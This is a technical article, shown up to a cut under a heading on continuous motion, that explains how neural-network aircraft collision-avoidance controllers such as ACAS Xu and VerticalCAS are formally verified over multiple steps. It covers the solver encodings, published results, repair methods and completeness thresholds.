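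| Highest $h$ (ft) | 50 | 66.0 | 80.4 | 93.4 | 105.0 | 115.5 | 125.0 | 133.5 | 141.1 |

These numbers are easy to confirm by hand. Below 200 ft, each step gives $0.9h + 20 + d$, so a lower starting $h$ and a lower disturbance always lead to a lower final $h$. This shortcut doesn't work for a real network, because a slightly lower starting $h$ may produce a different advisory and a very different final $h$.

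A simulation that drew its starts and disturbances uniformly at random would almost never find the violation at step 7. Even a start at 0 ft ends at 104.3 ft without disturbances, and no start above about 1.8 ft can end below 100 ft, whatever the disturbances.

The table also shows how good bounds save work. Since $h$ stays below 200 ft at every step shown, the ReLU is always active, and the solver can set all the binary variables to 1 before it begins. It would need to consider both the active and inactive cases only from step 27, when the highest possible $h$ first passes 200 ft.

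### From scores to an advisory

A collision-avoidance network outputs several scores, and the controller must compare them. VerticalCAS issues the advisory with the highest score. In the version of ACAS Xu that Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, analyse, the scores work as costs and the lowest one wins. To encode the highest-score rule, an engineer can give each advisory $i$ a binary variable $a_i$, require exactly one of them to equal 1, and add

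$$y_i \ge y_j - M(1 - a_i) \qquad \text{for every } j \ne i$$

where $y_i$ is the score of advisory $i$ and $M$ is a number larger than any possible difference between scores. If $a_i = 1$, advisory $i$ must score at least as well as all the others. If $a_i = 0$, the inequality has no effect. Five advisories need five binary variables and 20 inequalities. When two scores tie exactly, these constraints allow either advisory, whereas the real software always breaks the tie in the same way. The solver might therefore return a counterexample that the aircraft could never reproduce, but it cannot miss a real one for this reason.

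The chosen advisory also determines which network runs next. ACAS Xu has a network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of $\tau$, so $a_i$ from one step activates the constraints of the matching network in the next. In the worst case, every step must contain a copy of every network that might run. For VerticalCAS, that means nine networks and, as Akintunde and colleagues note, nine more binary variables to choose between them.

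The encoding can often leave out most of the 45 networks. An encounter normally begins with "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory, so the first step needs only one network. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that if both aircraft stay at the same altitude, $\tau$ remains 0 and only five networks can run. If the aircraft are closing vertically, $\tau$ falls by one each second, so the controller moves through the other networks.

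### Pilots, intruders and turns

The vertical motion in VerticalCAS is already linear if each aircraft holds a constant acceleration for the whole second. The solver can choose any values within fixed limits for the pilot's and the intruder's accelerations. Engineers call this freedom nondeterminism, and the simplest way to encode it is as a variable with limits, like $d$ in the invented example.

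Akintunde and colleagues use a short list of accelerations instead of a continuous range. Under "do not descend", for instance, a pilot who isn't yet complying may accelerate at anything from $g/4$ to $g/3$, and they reduce this range to $g/4$, $7g/24$ and $g/3$. They need a finite list because their method also handles properties that must hold whichever acceleration comes next. Strictly, though, a proof over these three values doesn't cover the other accelerations in the range. For a plain safety property, a continuous variable would cover the whole range without adding any binary variables.

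Turns are harder because a turning aircraft's position depends on the sine and cosine of its heading. An engineer might replace each second of the turn with a straight line along the heading at the start of that second. For an aircraft flying at 700 ft/s and turning at 3 degrees per second, this approximation misplaces the aircraft by about 18 ft after one second and about 180 ft after ten. The NMAC radius is 500 ft, so an error of 180 ft could easily change the result.

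Bak and Tran avoid this error by describing the aircraft's velocity with its two components, $v_x$ and $v_y$, instead of its speed and heading. At a fixed turn rate $c$, the components obey

$$\dot v_x = -c\,v_y, \qquad \dot v_y = c\,v_x$$

which is linear. Each of the five advisories then has its own matrix, and multiplying the state by that matrix gives the exact position and velocity one second later. The curvature returns at the network's input, however, because the network expects a distance and two angles, and computing those takes a square root and arctangents. Bak and Tran round the state to a grid before running the network. This slightly changes the controller, so they refine the grid until they either prove the rounded system safe or find a collision that the original network also allows.

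With a mixed-integer solver, the usual alternative is to approximate the curved functions with straight pieces. Akintunde and colleagues note that these approximations can be made arbitrarily precise. To keep the check sound, the engineer must add the remaining error to the model as a further disturbance. Otherwise, the proof applies to an aircraft that moves slightly differently from the real one.

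Studies also treat reaction time differently. Bak and Tran assume that the ownship obeys each advisory immediately, has perfect sensors and meets an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They acknowledge that these assumptions are strong, but argue that the system should at least be safe under them. A collision in such favourable conditions is therefore stronger evidence against a controller than a proof of safety is in its favour. Clavière and colleagues allow the controller up to one second to compute, so an advisory based on one sample takes effect only at the next. In their encounters the ownship flies at 700 ft/s and the intruder at 600 ft/s, so head-on aircraft come 1,300 ft closer during that delay.

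### What happens between two steps

A model that checks the aircraft's positions once a second can miss an NMAC. At a closing speed of 1,300 ft/s, an intruder crosses the 1,000 ft width of the NMAC region in 0.77 seconds. It could be 600 ft ahead of the ownship at one check, fly through the ownship's position, and be 700 ft behind it at the next, without either check detecting a violation.

Bak and Tran state that they check for collisions only once a second. Their search covers a wide range of positions, so if a collision falls between checks, the search may well catch a similar encounter in which the aircraft are a few hundred feet further along at the time of the check. This is not guaranteed, because the controller would have made its decisions at slightly different points and might have chosen differently. Clavière and colleagues call the earlier method of Julian and Kochenderfer "not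 totally sound" for the same reason.

Their remedy is validated simulation, which computes a box guaranteed to contain the aircraft's whole path during an interval, not just its endpoint. They divide each second into ten intervals to keep the boxes small, then compare every box with the collision region. Bak and Tran suggest that their method could also cover continuous time, by enlarging the initial set enough to include the motion between checks. Both approaches over-approximate, so some of the reported collisions may be false.

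A mixed-integer model could use a simpler version of this idea. If it checked positions ten times a second, an intruder closing at 1,300 ft/s would never be more than 65 ft from a checked position, so adding 65 ft to the NMAC radius would cover the gaps between checks. The network still runs only once a second, so the extra checks would not require more copies of it in the model.

### How a solver reaches an answer

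There are two main ways to decide whether the finished set of constraints has a solution. The first is satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines a satisfiability solver for the either-or choices with a second solver for the arithmetic. The obvious encoding treats each ReLU as a choice between active and inactive, which can produce $2^n$ separate cases for $n$ units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that this growth also occurs in practice. Earlier dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

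Reluplex puts the choices off for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm that repeatedly adjusts variables until they satisfy a set of linear constraints. Reluplex treats a unit's input $z$ and output $x$ as separate variables and lets them temporarily violate $x = \max(0, z)$. If the current values are $z = -3$ and $x = 2$, for example, it may change $x$ to 0 or $z$ to 2, update the variables that depend on the change, and move on to the next violated constraint. It splits a unit into two cases only when such repairs are not enough, which *Toward Scalable Verification* calls lazy splitting.

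*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that Reluplex works because it handles the ReLU as a built-in constraint, rather than merely as a pair of alternatives. Many units never need to be split into separate cases, which allowed Katz and colleagues to prove properties of the ACAS Xu networks. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on the same procedure for convolutional networks, which often process images.

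The second way is mixed-integer linear programming, which uses optimisation software to solve linear constraints on both real and whole-number variables. The property holds exactly when the constraints have no solution. The solver first lets every binary variable take fractional values, which leaves an ordinary linear problem. If this looser problem has no solution, no violation exists. Otherwise the solver picks a variable with a fractional value, tries it as 0 and as 1, and repeats the process in each branch, dropping any branch that becomes impossible. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues used this approach on two networks built by Boeing in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*.

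An optimiser can also compute a margin. In the invented example, minimising $h_8$ shows that the aircraft clear the 100 ft limit by at least 8.2 ft, which is more informative to a designer than "safe". But optimisers usually calculate with rounded numbers. Gurobi, the commercial solver that Akintunde and colleagues use, by default treats a constraint as satisfied even if it is violated by up to 10⁻⁶.

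If the aircraft's motion is piecewise linear, engineers can write it as additional ReLU layers. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) describes earlier work that joined a controller to a network representing the motion and verified the two together. The whole encounter becomes one much deeper network, so a tool designed for a single pass through a network can check several seconds of flight.

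### How the cost grows

Each of the ACAS Xu research networks has 300 ReLUs, so each copy of a network needs up to 300 binary variables. The table shows the totals, excluding the few variables that select the advisory. The last column gives the number of possible paths if a pilot or intruder has three choices each second.

| Steps | Binary variables, one network per step | Binary variables, five networks per step | Paths with three choices per step |
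|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1,500 | 3 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 6,000 | 30,000 | 3.5 billion |
| 60 | 18,000 | 90,000 | 4 × 10²⁸ |

The number of variables grows in proportion to the horizon, but each undecided variable can double the solving time. With one network per step, 20 steps allow up to $2^{6000}$ combinations. Bounds usually fix many of the units in advance, but fewer at later steps, because uncertainty about the aircraft's position accumulates and widens the bounds. A check of 20 steps can therefore take far more than twice as long as a check of ten.

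The number of paths matters most when the solver handles each path separately. Akintunde and colleagues compared a single large program, in which binary variables encode the choice of path, with a collection of smaller programs that can run in parallel and stop at the first violation. In one toy problem, an agent crosses a slippery three-by-three grid and may slide in any of three directions. The single program took 3,476 seconds to prove eight steps safe, while the separate programs took about 10 seconds when run one after another. The separate programs took 33 seconds for nine steps and 111 seconds for ten. Each extra step took slightly more than three times as long, roughly as expected from three possible outcomes per step. The single program was slower because it used one loose set of bounds for all three outcomes. It was usually faster on VerticalCAS, where the bounds stayed tight.

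Clavière and colleagues face similar growth because their method tracks boxes of states, and each box can lead to as many as five new ones, one per advisory. They merge neighbouring boxes whenever the total exceeds a limit, so the running time grows only linearly with the horizon, but every merger adds states that the aircraft may be unable to reach. Kouvaros and colleagues call scalability the biggest challenge in applying formal methods to industrial networks, and say the need for progress is even more evident for closed loops.

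### Why the horizon has to be fixed

Knowing whether the aircraft can ever reach an unsafe state, in any number of steps, would be more useful. Akintunde and colleagues proved that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it for every system of a neural controller and a piecewise-linear environment. This is true even if the environment is deterministic, so that each state has only one successor.

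The proof uses such a system to imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine will eventually halt. The system stores the machine's situation in four numbers: its internal state, the symbol it is reading, and the tape to the left and to the right, each written as a decimal with the nearest symbol first.

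Suppose the left side is 0.21, the current symbol is 1 and the right side is 0.122. The machine writes a 2 and moves right. The new left side is $(2 + 0.21)/10 = 0.221$. Multiplying the right side by ten gives 1.22. Its whole part, 1, is the next symbol to read, and the remainder, 0.22, is the new right side. The whole-part function has jumps, which a ReLU network can't reproduce exactly. But the tape uses only the symbols 0, 1 and 2, so the remainder is always below 0.3. This leaves gaps between the possible values, and a piecewise-linear function can rise from one whole number to the next within those gaps.

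Each step of the system therefore carries out one step of the machine, and the system reaches the designated state exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that could always decide reachability would also decide halting, which is impossible. The environment can simulate the machine while the network outputs a constant, or the network can simulate it while the environment passes the result back, so simplifying only one of the two does not make the problem decidable.

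The proof relies on numbers with unlimited digits, which no avionics computer can store, and it rules out only a method that works for every system. It may still be possible to prove a particular controller safe for all time. However, Clavière and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable for non-linear motion, such as that of a turning aircraft, whatever the kind of controller.

Fixing the horizon makes the question decidable. Akintunde and colleagues state their properties in a bounded form of computation tree logic (CTL), a formal language for claims about branching futures, such as "on every path, the aircraft are separated after five steps". They show that checking these properties is in coNExpTime, which means that when a property fails, an algorithm can verify evidence of the failure in exponential time, though that evidence may be exponentially large. They also show that the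 problem is PSpace-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input.

Much of that difficulty comes from properties that mix "on every path" with "on some path". A plain safety check only looks for one bad path, and Akintunde and colleagues show in the journal version that this case is coNP-complete. Any violation therefore has a reasonably short counterexample that a computer can verify quickly, although finding it may take exponential time.

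The paper describes its approach as "technically different" from bounded model checking but similar in aim, since both look for faults that appear within a few steps without exploring the whole system. Its logic can express more than the original method's formulas, and it uses an optimiser where Biere and colleagues used a satisfiability solver. For a plain safety property, however, both methods check the same thing.

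## What have checks of collision-avoidance networks found?

Most published checks date from 2017 to 2023 and cover the ACAS Xu research networks, the simplified VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, or prototypes for small drones. Some found real faults. Others proved networks safe, but only against intruders that fly very predictably. Researchers began by checking one decision at a time.

### Ten properties of a single decision

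Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, and these properties became a popular benchmark for verification tools. Each property specifies a range of encounters and restricts what the network may advise in them. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues summarise all ten in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*. For example, if the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 ft straight ahead, the network must not advise "clear of conflict", whether the aircraft are meeting head-on (property 3) or the ownship is catching up from behind (property 4). If the intruder is far away and moving off, the network must advise "clear of conflict" (properties 6 and 10). If the aircraft still have 100 seconds before they lose vertical separation, the network must not suddenly advise a strong turn (property 7).

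Some of the properties are weak. Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below 1,500 when the intruder is distant and much slower. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues argue that this number is an artefact of how the designers scaled the scores, and that the property should instead require the network to choose "clear of conflict". Property 5 requires a strong right turn when an intruder passes 250 to 500 ft away on the left with no vertical separation remaining, by which time the near mid-air collision has already begun.

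A network could satisfy all ten properties and still fail in a simple encounter. Suppose it advises "clear of conflict" except in the few small regions where a property requires something else. An intruder approaches head-on at the same altitude, with the ownship flying at 980 ft/s and the intruder at 960 ft/s. The network advises no turn until the intruder is 1,800 ft away, then advises a strong one, which satisfies property 3. The intruder is then 1,300 ft from the NMAC region and closing at 1,940 ft/s, so it arrives in 0.67 seconds. In that time, a turn of 3 degrees per second moves the ownship about 12 ft sideways. Usually the network would not advise the turn at all, because it issues advisories once a second and the intruder crosses the 300 ft band covered by the property in 0.15 seconds.

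The ten properties do not rule out such a network, although nobody would train one on purpose. They cover encounters in which the right action is obvious, but not the earlier moment when a turn would still have avoided a collision.

### Thousands of unsafe advisories

Julian and colleagues derived properties that do cover that moment. For each VerticalCAS advisory, they computed where an intruder can be without ending up in the NMAC region. If the ownship climbs or descends at rate $v$, and the advisory requires it to accelerate at $a$ until it reaches rate $w$, its change in height after $t$ seconds is

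$$h(t)=\begin{cases} v\,t+\tfrac{1}{2}a\,t^2 & \text{before it reaches } w\\[4pt] w\,t-\dfrac{(w-v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards}\end{cases}$$

For instance, an aircraft in level flight that accelerates at $g/4$ towards a climb rate of 1,500 ft/min reaches that rate after 3.1 seconds and is 211 ft higher after ten seconds. An intruder that stays at the original altitude is then safely below it.

An advisory is safeable if the strongest climb or descent available one second later would still avoid a near mid-air collision (NMAC), even after the worst response to the first advisory. The network fails wherever it gives an unsafeable advisory when a safeable one was available.

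Reluplex can handle only linear constraints, and the boundaries of these regions are parabolas. Julian and colleagues replaced each curve with straight segments, placed so that the unsafe region could only grow. They also divided the possible climb rates into 100 narrow bands. This produced 42,032 queries for the nine networks. Reluplex solved them in 11 hours on nine threads and found counterexamples for 3,957 queries (9.4%).

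About two-thirds of the counterexamples involve "clear of conflict", and they are most common around seven seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. One shows a real fault, in which the network advises "clear of conflict" across a large part of the unsafe region when a collision is imminent. Others exist because the test is very strict. The regions in which "climb" and "descend" are unsafe can meet at a single point, so a network passes only if it switches between the two advisories exactly there, and a trained approximation will always be slightly off. Julian and colleagues therefore suggested judging the network only in states where at least two advisories are safeable.

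The number of counterexamples depends on how finely the queries divide the region, so it does not measure danger. For the network that runs after "clear of conflict", the main experiment produced 456 counterexamples. A second experiment with smaller regions produced 1,476 for the same network, whether the straight segments lasted an eighth of a second or two seconds. Some of the states in these counterexamples may also never occur in flight, because earlier advisories would have steered the aircraft away from them.

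### Small changes in the input

A network that imitates a table should behave sensibly between the grid points of the table. Irfan, Julian and colleagues, in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, tested this on prototype networks for ACAS sXu, the variant for small drones. They asked whether the networks were locally robust, which means that a small change in the input does not change the advisory:

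$$\|x-x'\|\le r \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{advisory}(x')=\mathrm{advisory}(x)$$

No network can be robust right beside a boundary between two advisories, so the team left those areas out of the check. They grouped neighbouring grid points with the same best advisory into boxes. Marabou, a network verification tool, then searched each box for a point where the network gave a different advisory. When it found one, the team split the box into smaller pieces to find out how much of it was free of such points.

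The check covered a sample of about 1% of the boxes, 36,375 in all, from 45 networks. Marabou finished half of the queries in three seconds or less, but 95 boxes needed a time limit of two hours. The robust share of the tested volume was 99.66% in the median network and 67.03% in the worst. Every network gave the wrong advisory at some points.

Neither number shows whether the drone would collide. A weak left turn in place of a strong one may do no harm, particularly if the network corrects it a second later. A network can also be robust around a grid point where it gives the wrong advisory. Irfan and colleagues therefore went on to check whole encounters.

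### An exact search over six seconds

Akintunde and colleagues ran their exact mixed-integer check on a version of VerticalCAS with nine networks of 100 hidden units each. The ownship starts 129 to 133 ft above an intruder in level flight and descends towards it, 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The team tried four rates of descent from 19.5 to 28.5 ft/s and gave the pilot three possible accelerations each second. They checked whether the aircraft would be more than 100 ft apart in altitude after each second, up to six.

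At the slowest descent rate, the aircraft could not come within 100 ft of each other at any of the six steps, but at the fastest they could at four of them. At a descent rate of 22.5 ft/s, the solver found a run in which the network advises a climb every second, yet the aircraft are only 97.7 ft apart after three seconds.

This run is easy to check by hand. The pilot responds at $g/4$, so the ownship takes almost three seconds to stop descending and loses about 31 ft of height, which reduces the separation from 129 ft to 98 ft. At $g/3$ it would have lost about 19 ft, leaving about 110 ft of separation. So the network gave the right advisory from the start, and the violation came from a close starting position and a slow response. The violation was not an NMAC, because the aircraft still had 22 seconds before they lost horizontal separation and the ownship later climbed clear.

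The solver found this violation in 1.7 seconds on a desktop computer with eight parallel processes. Proofs took much longer. With three possible accelerations each second, there are 729 possible paths over six seconds, and the six-step proof for the slowest descent took 797 seconds. Each extra second of flight multiplied the running time by roughly four. If that growth continued, a proof covering 20 seconds of flight would take thousands of years.

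### Following sets of states through an encounter

Set-based reachability covers longer encounters by overestimating the set of states the aircraft can reach. Julian and Kochenderfer divide the state space into small cells. For each cell, they use ReluVal, a tool that computes bounds on a network's outputs, to determine which advisories the network could give somewhere inside it. They assume the network could give any of those advisories anywhere in the cell, compute where the aircraft could be one second later, and mark every cell that this region touches. They repeat this step until the encounter ends. The marked cells include every state the aircraft can reach in the model, so the method never misses a violation there, but it can raise false alarms because the cells can also include states the aircraft cannot reach.

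The VerticalCAS check used 653,600 cells. ReluVal answered 52.5 million queries in 5.54 CPU-hours, and the rest of the computation used only the equations of motion. The check began 40 seconds before the aircraft lost horizontal separation, covered every altitude and climb rate on the grid, and allowed intruders to appear later from far above or below. With a level intruder and a pilot who always accelerated at the expected rate, the aircraft were at least 390 ft apart in altitude when they lost horizontal separation.

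Julian and Kochenderfer then widened the range of pilot responses until the proof failed. With an extra 5 ft/s² in either direction, the guaranteed separation fell to 101 ft, and the proof just held. With 6 ft/s², the separation fell to 12 ft, and the proof failed. A margin of 5 ft/s² is generous, because it includes every response to a climb or descent advisory that the designers assumed when computing the table. It doesn't quite include the accelerations they allowed under "clear of conflict". The proof differs more from the design model in its treatment of the intruder, which could accelerate at up to an eighth of g in the design model but could only fly level in the proof.

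The safety margin was much smaller for turns. Verifying HorizontalCAS took 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 CPU-hours. The proof guaranteed 1,046 ft of horizontal separation if the ownship turned at exactly the expected rate and the intruder did not turn. Relaxing both assumptions slightly made an NMAC reachable. The ownship was also slightly faster than the intruder, at 200 ft/s against 185 ft/s. When Julian and Kochenderfer gave both aircraft the same speed, they could not prove safety, partly because of over-approximation. They add that no such proof is possible when the intruder can manoeuvre as well as the ownship, since it could then chase the ownship into a collision.

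The most instructive failure occurred when the pilot responded late. Suppose the intruder is slightly above the ownship, and the network advises a descent. The pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb, so the ownship rises past the intruder. The network then advises a climb, just as the pilot begins to descend. Each advisory is reasonable for the geometry at that moment, but the sequence keeps both aircraft at about the same altitude. With a delay of up to three seconds, the check found many reachable NMACs of this kind.

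Sensor error caused similar trouble in HorizontalCAS. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed the measured position to be wrong by up to 5% of the distance, ReluVal took about 100 times longer. In many cells, the network could then advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, whatever the previous advisory, so the method could not rule out endless reversals.

Irfan and colleagues applied the same method to the ACAS sXu prototypes, for an ownship at 186 ft/s and a straight-flying intruder at 142 ft/s. They first used 6.86 million cells and could not rule out an NMAC. With 34.6 million cells, they proved a separation of at least 1,000 ft for the same networks, so the first result was a false alarm. The finer check took about four hours per network.

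They also ran the check on the table from which the networks had learned, and could guarantee a separation of only 781 ft. When they allowed both aircraft's turn rates to vary by 0.1 degrees per second, they could guarantee 819 ft for the networks but only 410 ft for the table, below the required 500 ft. At 0.2 degrees per second, neither passed. The aircraft may stay farther apart than the method can prove, and the over-approximation may be worse for the table. Still, the comparison gives no sign that compression made the prototype less safe.

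### Conflicting results for ACAS Xu

Checks of the larger ACAS Xu networks have been less reassuring. Clavière and colleagues considered an intruder that enters a circle of 8,000 ft around the ownship at the same altitude and flies straight, and they followed each encounter for up to 20 seconds. They divided the possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 boxes, and split a box further when they could not prove it safe. After about 12 days on 24 processor cores, they had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe. The share was lowest, at about 75%, for intruders approaching from the front left or front right.

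The other 9.7% are not necessarily unsafe, because the team merged boxes whenever there were more than five, and merging adds unreachable states. Also, no controller could have reached 100% under the team's assumptions. In an exactly head-on encounter, the aircraft close at 1,300 ft/s and the first advisory takes effect after one second. Even if that advisory is a strong turn and the ownship holds it, the aircraft pass about 485 ft apart, which counts as a collision in this model. The 9.7% therefore include some unavoidable collisions and probably some false alarms. They may also include real faults, but the method cannot distinguish these from the rest. Clavière and colleagues propose adding a separate search for actual collisions.

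Boxes are a crude way to store a set, because they lose the connections between variables. If an aircraft's position depends on how long it has been turning, a box records the range of positions and the range of headings but not which belong together. A star set keeps this information. It describes a set of states as

$$\Big\{\,c+\sum_{i}\alpha_i v_i \;:\; A\alpha\le d\,\Big\}$$

where $c$ is a centre point, the $v_i$ are directions, and the inequalities limit how far the set extends along each direction. The weighted sums in a network change only $c$ and the $v_i$, so computing them is exact and cheap. A ReLU whose input may be positive or negative splits the star in two. One half gains the constraint that the input is positive, and the other has its output set to zero.

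For example, let $x = 1 + 2\alpha$ with $-1\le\alpha\le 1$, so $x$ runs from −1 to 3. If the unit computes $z = 2x-2$, then $z = 4\alpha$. The ReLU produces one star with $0\le\alpha\le1$, where the output is $4\alpha$, and one with $-1\le\alpha\le0$, where the output is zero. Both stars are still defined in terms of $\alpha$, so the tool can trace each output back to the starting states that produced it. The tool then splits the stars again by advisory and advances each part under its own advisory.

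In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2023) used star sets to check ten encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, involving five of the 45 networks. Two tools, NNV and nnenum, found all ten safe. According to an earlier version of the study, the team varied the ownship's starting position by 100 ft in each direction with NNV, except in one tail chase, where they varied only one direction because the number of sets exhausted the computer's memory. With nnenum, they varied the position by 5,000 ft in one direction and 200 ft in the other. However, nnenum replaces the curved motion of the aircraft with a local linear approximation. The team supports this approximation by comparing the results with simulations, which is weaker than a strict bound on the error.

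The encounters were also fairly gentle. In nine of the ten, the aircraft flew in roughly the same direction, because traffic rules normally put opposing traffic at different altitudes. In the only head-on case, they started 120,000 ft apart, which gave the system about 100 seconds to respond.

In 2022, Bak and Tran, who also worked on the ten encounters, found collisions that the original networks allow, even under favourable assumptions about the ownship, its sensors and the intruder. These collisions are compatible with the proofs for the ten encounters, because those encounters cover only a small part of the state space. But a single real collision disproves the claim that the networks are safe in every encounter.

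*Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers* (Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues) combines nnenum with Verse, a library for verifying systems with several interacting vehicles. nnenum computes the possible advisories, and Verse computes where they could take the aircraft. The intruder always acts as if it were clear of conflict. Its measured position contains random noise, which makes the model more realistic than one with perfect sensors. The guarantee is weaker, though, because Verse estimates from simulated flights how fast neighbouring trajectories spread apart, and this estimate is correct only with high probability.

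The table lists the multi-step checks with reported outcomes. All are from 2019 to 2023, so their running times reflect older tools and computers.

| Study | Networks | Method | Encounters and horizon | Intruder | Result | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akintunde and colleagues | VerticalCAS | Exact | Ownship 129–133 ft above; 1–6 s | Level | Safe at the slowest descent; under 100 ft of vertical separation at faster ones | Up to 797 s |
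| Julian and Kochenderfer | VerticalCAS | Over-approximation | All gridded states; 40 s | Level | At least 390 ft vertically | 5.54 CPU-hours for the network queries |
| Julian and Kochenderfer | HorizontalCAS | Over-approximation | All gridded states at fixed speeds; 80 s | Straight | At least 1,046 ft horizontally | 227 CPU-hours for the network queries |
| Irfan and colleagues | ACAS sXu prototype | Over-approximation | All gridded states at fixed speeds; 100 s | Straight | At least 1,000 ft horizontally | About 4 hours per network |
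| Clavière and colleagues | ACAS Xu | Over-approximation | Intruder enters at 8,000 ft; 20 s | Straight | 90.3% of starting states proved safe | About 12 days |
| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | ACAS Xu | Star sets | Ten chosen encounters, in 2 s steps | Constant speed | All ten safe | – |
| Bak and Tran | ACAS Xu | Over-approximation, refined to real collisions | Wide range of positions | Straight | Collisions found | – |

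### What developers do with a failure

The easiest repair is to add a rule around the network without changing it. Julian and Kochenderfer handled delayed pilot responses by limiting reversals. If the network would reverse the direction of its advice a second time, the system keeps the previous advisory. In the VerticalCAS model, this rule prevented every NMAC, even with a three-second delay. ACAS X's designers call such an adjustment an online cost, because the system applies it in flight rather than when it computes the table. The rule would be harmful in an encounter that needed a second reversal. The proof rules out this harm for level intruders but not for ones that change altitude.

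For HorizontalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer lowered the penalty for alerts, recomputed the table of training data and trained new networks on it. These networks turned earlier and remained provably safe when the turn rates of both aircraft varied by 0.2 degrees per second, but they also alerted more often. The proof covers a much smaller range of turn rates than the design model, in which the intruder may turn at up to 1 degree per second.

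Clavière and colleagues suggest that, without any retraining, a monitor could hand control to a more robust system whenever an encounter begins in a state they did not prove safe. They also suggest generating extra training data for intruders that approach from the front left and front right. To address the VerticalCAS counterexamples, Julian and colleagues recommend discouraging "clear of conflict" at short range in both the table and the networks.

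Retraining can change advisories anywhere in the state space, so each new network may contain new faults and needs a complete new check. Forbidding only the last action before a collision does not work, because the decisive mistake may have come much earlier. For example, a car that is already going too fast to stop has no safe action left, even though it has not yet hit anything.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a procedure called ReachECO. It follows sets of states forward until one of them could become unsafe, then looks for a different action that would keep that set safe. If none exists, it goes back one step and looks for a change there that keeps the system safe for one step longer. It also records sets from which no available action can prevent a later violation, so that it can avoid them.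 Once it has a remedy for every failure, a constraint solver searches for one controller that applies all of these changes and stays close to the original. The resulting patch is small and changes the controller's action only in the affected parts of the state space.

The team tested ReachECO on three standard control problems. In the first, a car must not run into a slower one ahead. ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers, taking about two seconds each when it was given the states from which a crash was unavoidable. It changed the action in 8.2% of the cells into which the controller divides its inputs. Retraining the same kind of controller on its failures also led to a proof of safety, but took 25 seconds and changed about 97% of the cells. Without the information about unavoidable crashes, ReachECO took 19 seconds, and another retraining method failed to make any of its controllers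 fully safe, even in simulation.

The second problem, a docking manoeuvre from a verification competition for neural control systems, required changes to fewer than 0.001% of the cells. In the third, a car had behaved safely in all 1,000 simulated runs, but the check found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO removed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that these cells may be either rare faults that the simulations missed or false alarms caused by the over-approximation.

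Nobody has reported using ReachECO on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. ReachECO requires a controller that divides the state space into a finite number of cells and takes one fixed action in each. The ACAS X table has this form if the system always uses the nearest grid point, but the ReLU networks that compress the table do not. Kresse and colleagues also describe scaling to more variables as the most important challenge ahead. The car-following task has two state variables, while each ACAS Xu network has five inputs.

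## When is a fixed number of steps enough?

In *On the Magnitude of Completeness Thresholds in Bounded Model Checking*, Bundala, Ouaknine and Worrell call a bounded check that finds no counterexample inconclusive, because a fault may lie beyond the last step checked. For some systems, though, engineers can identify a completeness threshold, which is a number $k$ such that if the system has no violation in its first $k$ steps, it has none at all.

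### Thresholds for finite systems

Clarke, Kroening and colleagues point out in *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking* that finding the smallest threshold is at least as hard as the original problem, because the threshold is 0 if the system is safe and the length of the shortest counterexample otherwise. Engineers therefore look for a larger number that depends only on how the system's states connect.

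For a requirement such as "no NMAC ever occurs", the diameter will do:

$$D=\max_{s\ \text{reachable}}\ \min\{\,i : s\ \text{can occur at step}\ i\,\}$$

A system's diameter $D$ is the smallest number of steps that is enough to get from the start to any reachable state. If the system can ever enter an unsafe state, it can do so within $D$ steps, so a check to that depth would find that state. A three-bit counter that starts at 0 and wraps round after 7 has a diameter of 7.

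The diameter is hard to compute because the solver must rule out a shorter route to each state. The recurrence diameter, the length of the longest path that never repeats a state, is easier to test. A shortest route never repeats a state, so the recurrence diameter is at least as large as the diameter and can safely replace it. The solver adds the condition that all states on the path differ, and once no path of the current length satisfies it, the check has gone deep enough. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* describes this use of loop-free paths to prove properties.

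The recurrence diameter can be far larger than the diameter. If each of a million states leads directly to all the others, the diameter is 1 and the recurrence diameter is 999,999. Clarke and colleagues name counters as the main cause of very long loop-free paths in hardware, and a 32-bit counter alone gives a path of over four billion steps. They also cite a study in which about a quarter of the circuit components had a diameter below 20. For software, however, *Proving Safety with Trace Automata and Bounded Model Checking* (2014) describes the diameter of non-trivial programs as unmanageably large in most cases.

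Some requirements concern a sequence of states, such as "the system never reverses its advice twice". Bundala and colleagues proved that the threshold for such requirements grows either linearly or exponentially with the recurrence diameter. An engineer can turn this example into a requirement about single states by adding a count of reversals to the state, though this makes the system larger.

### Why continuous motion gives no such number

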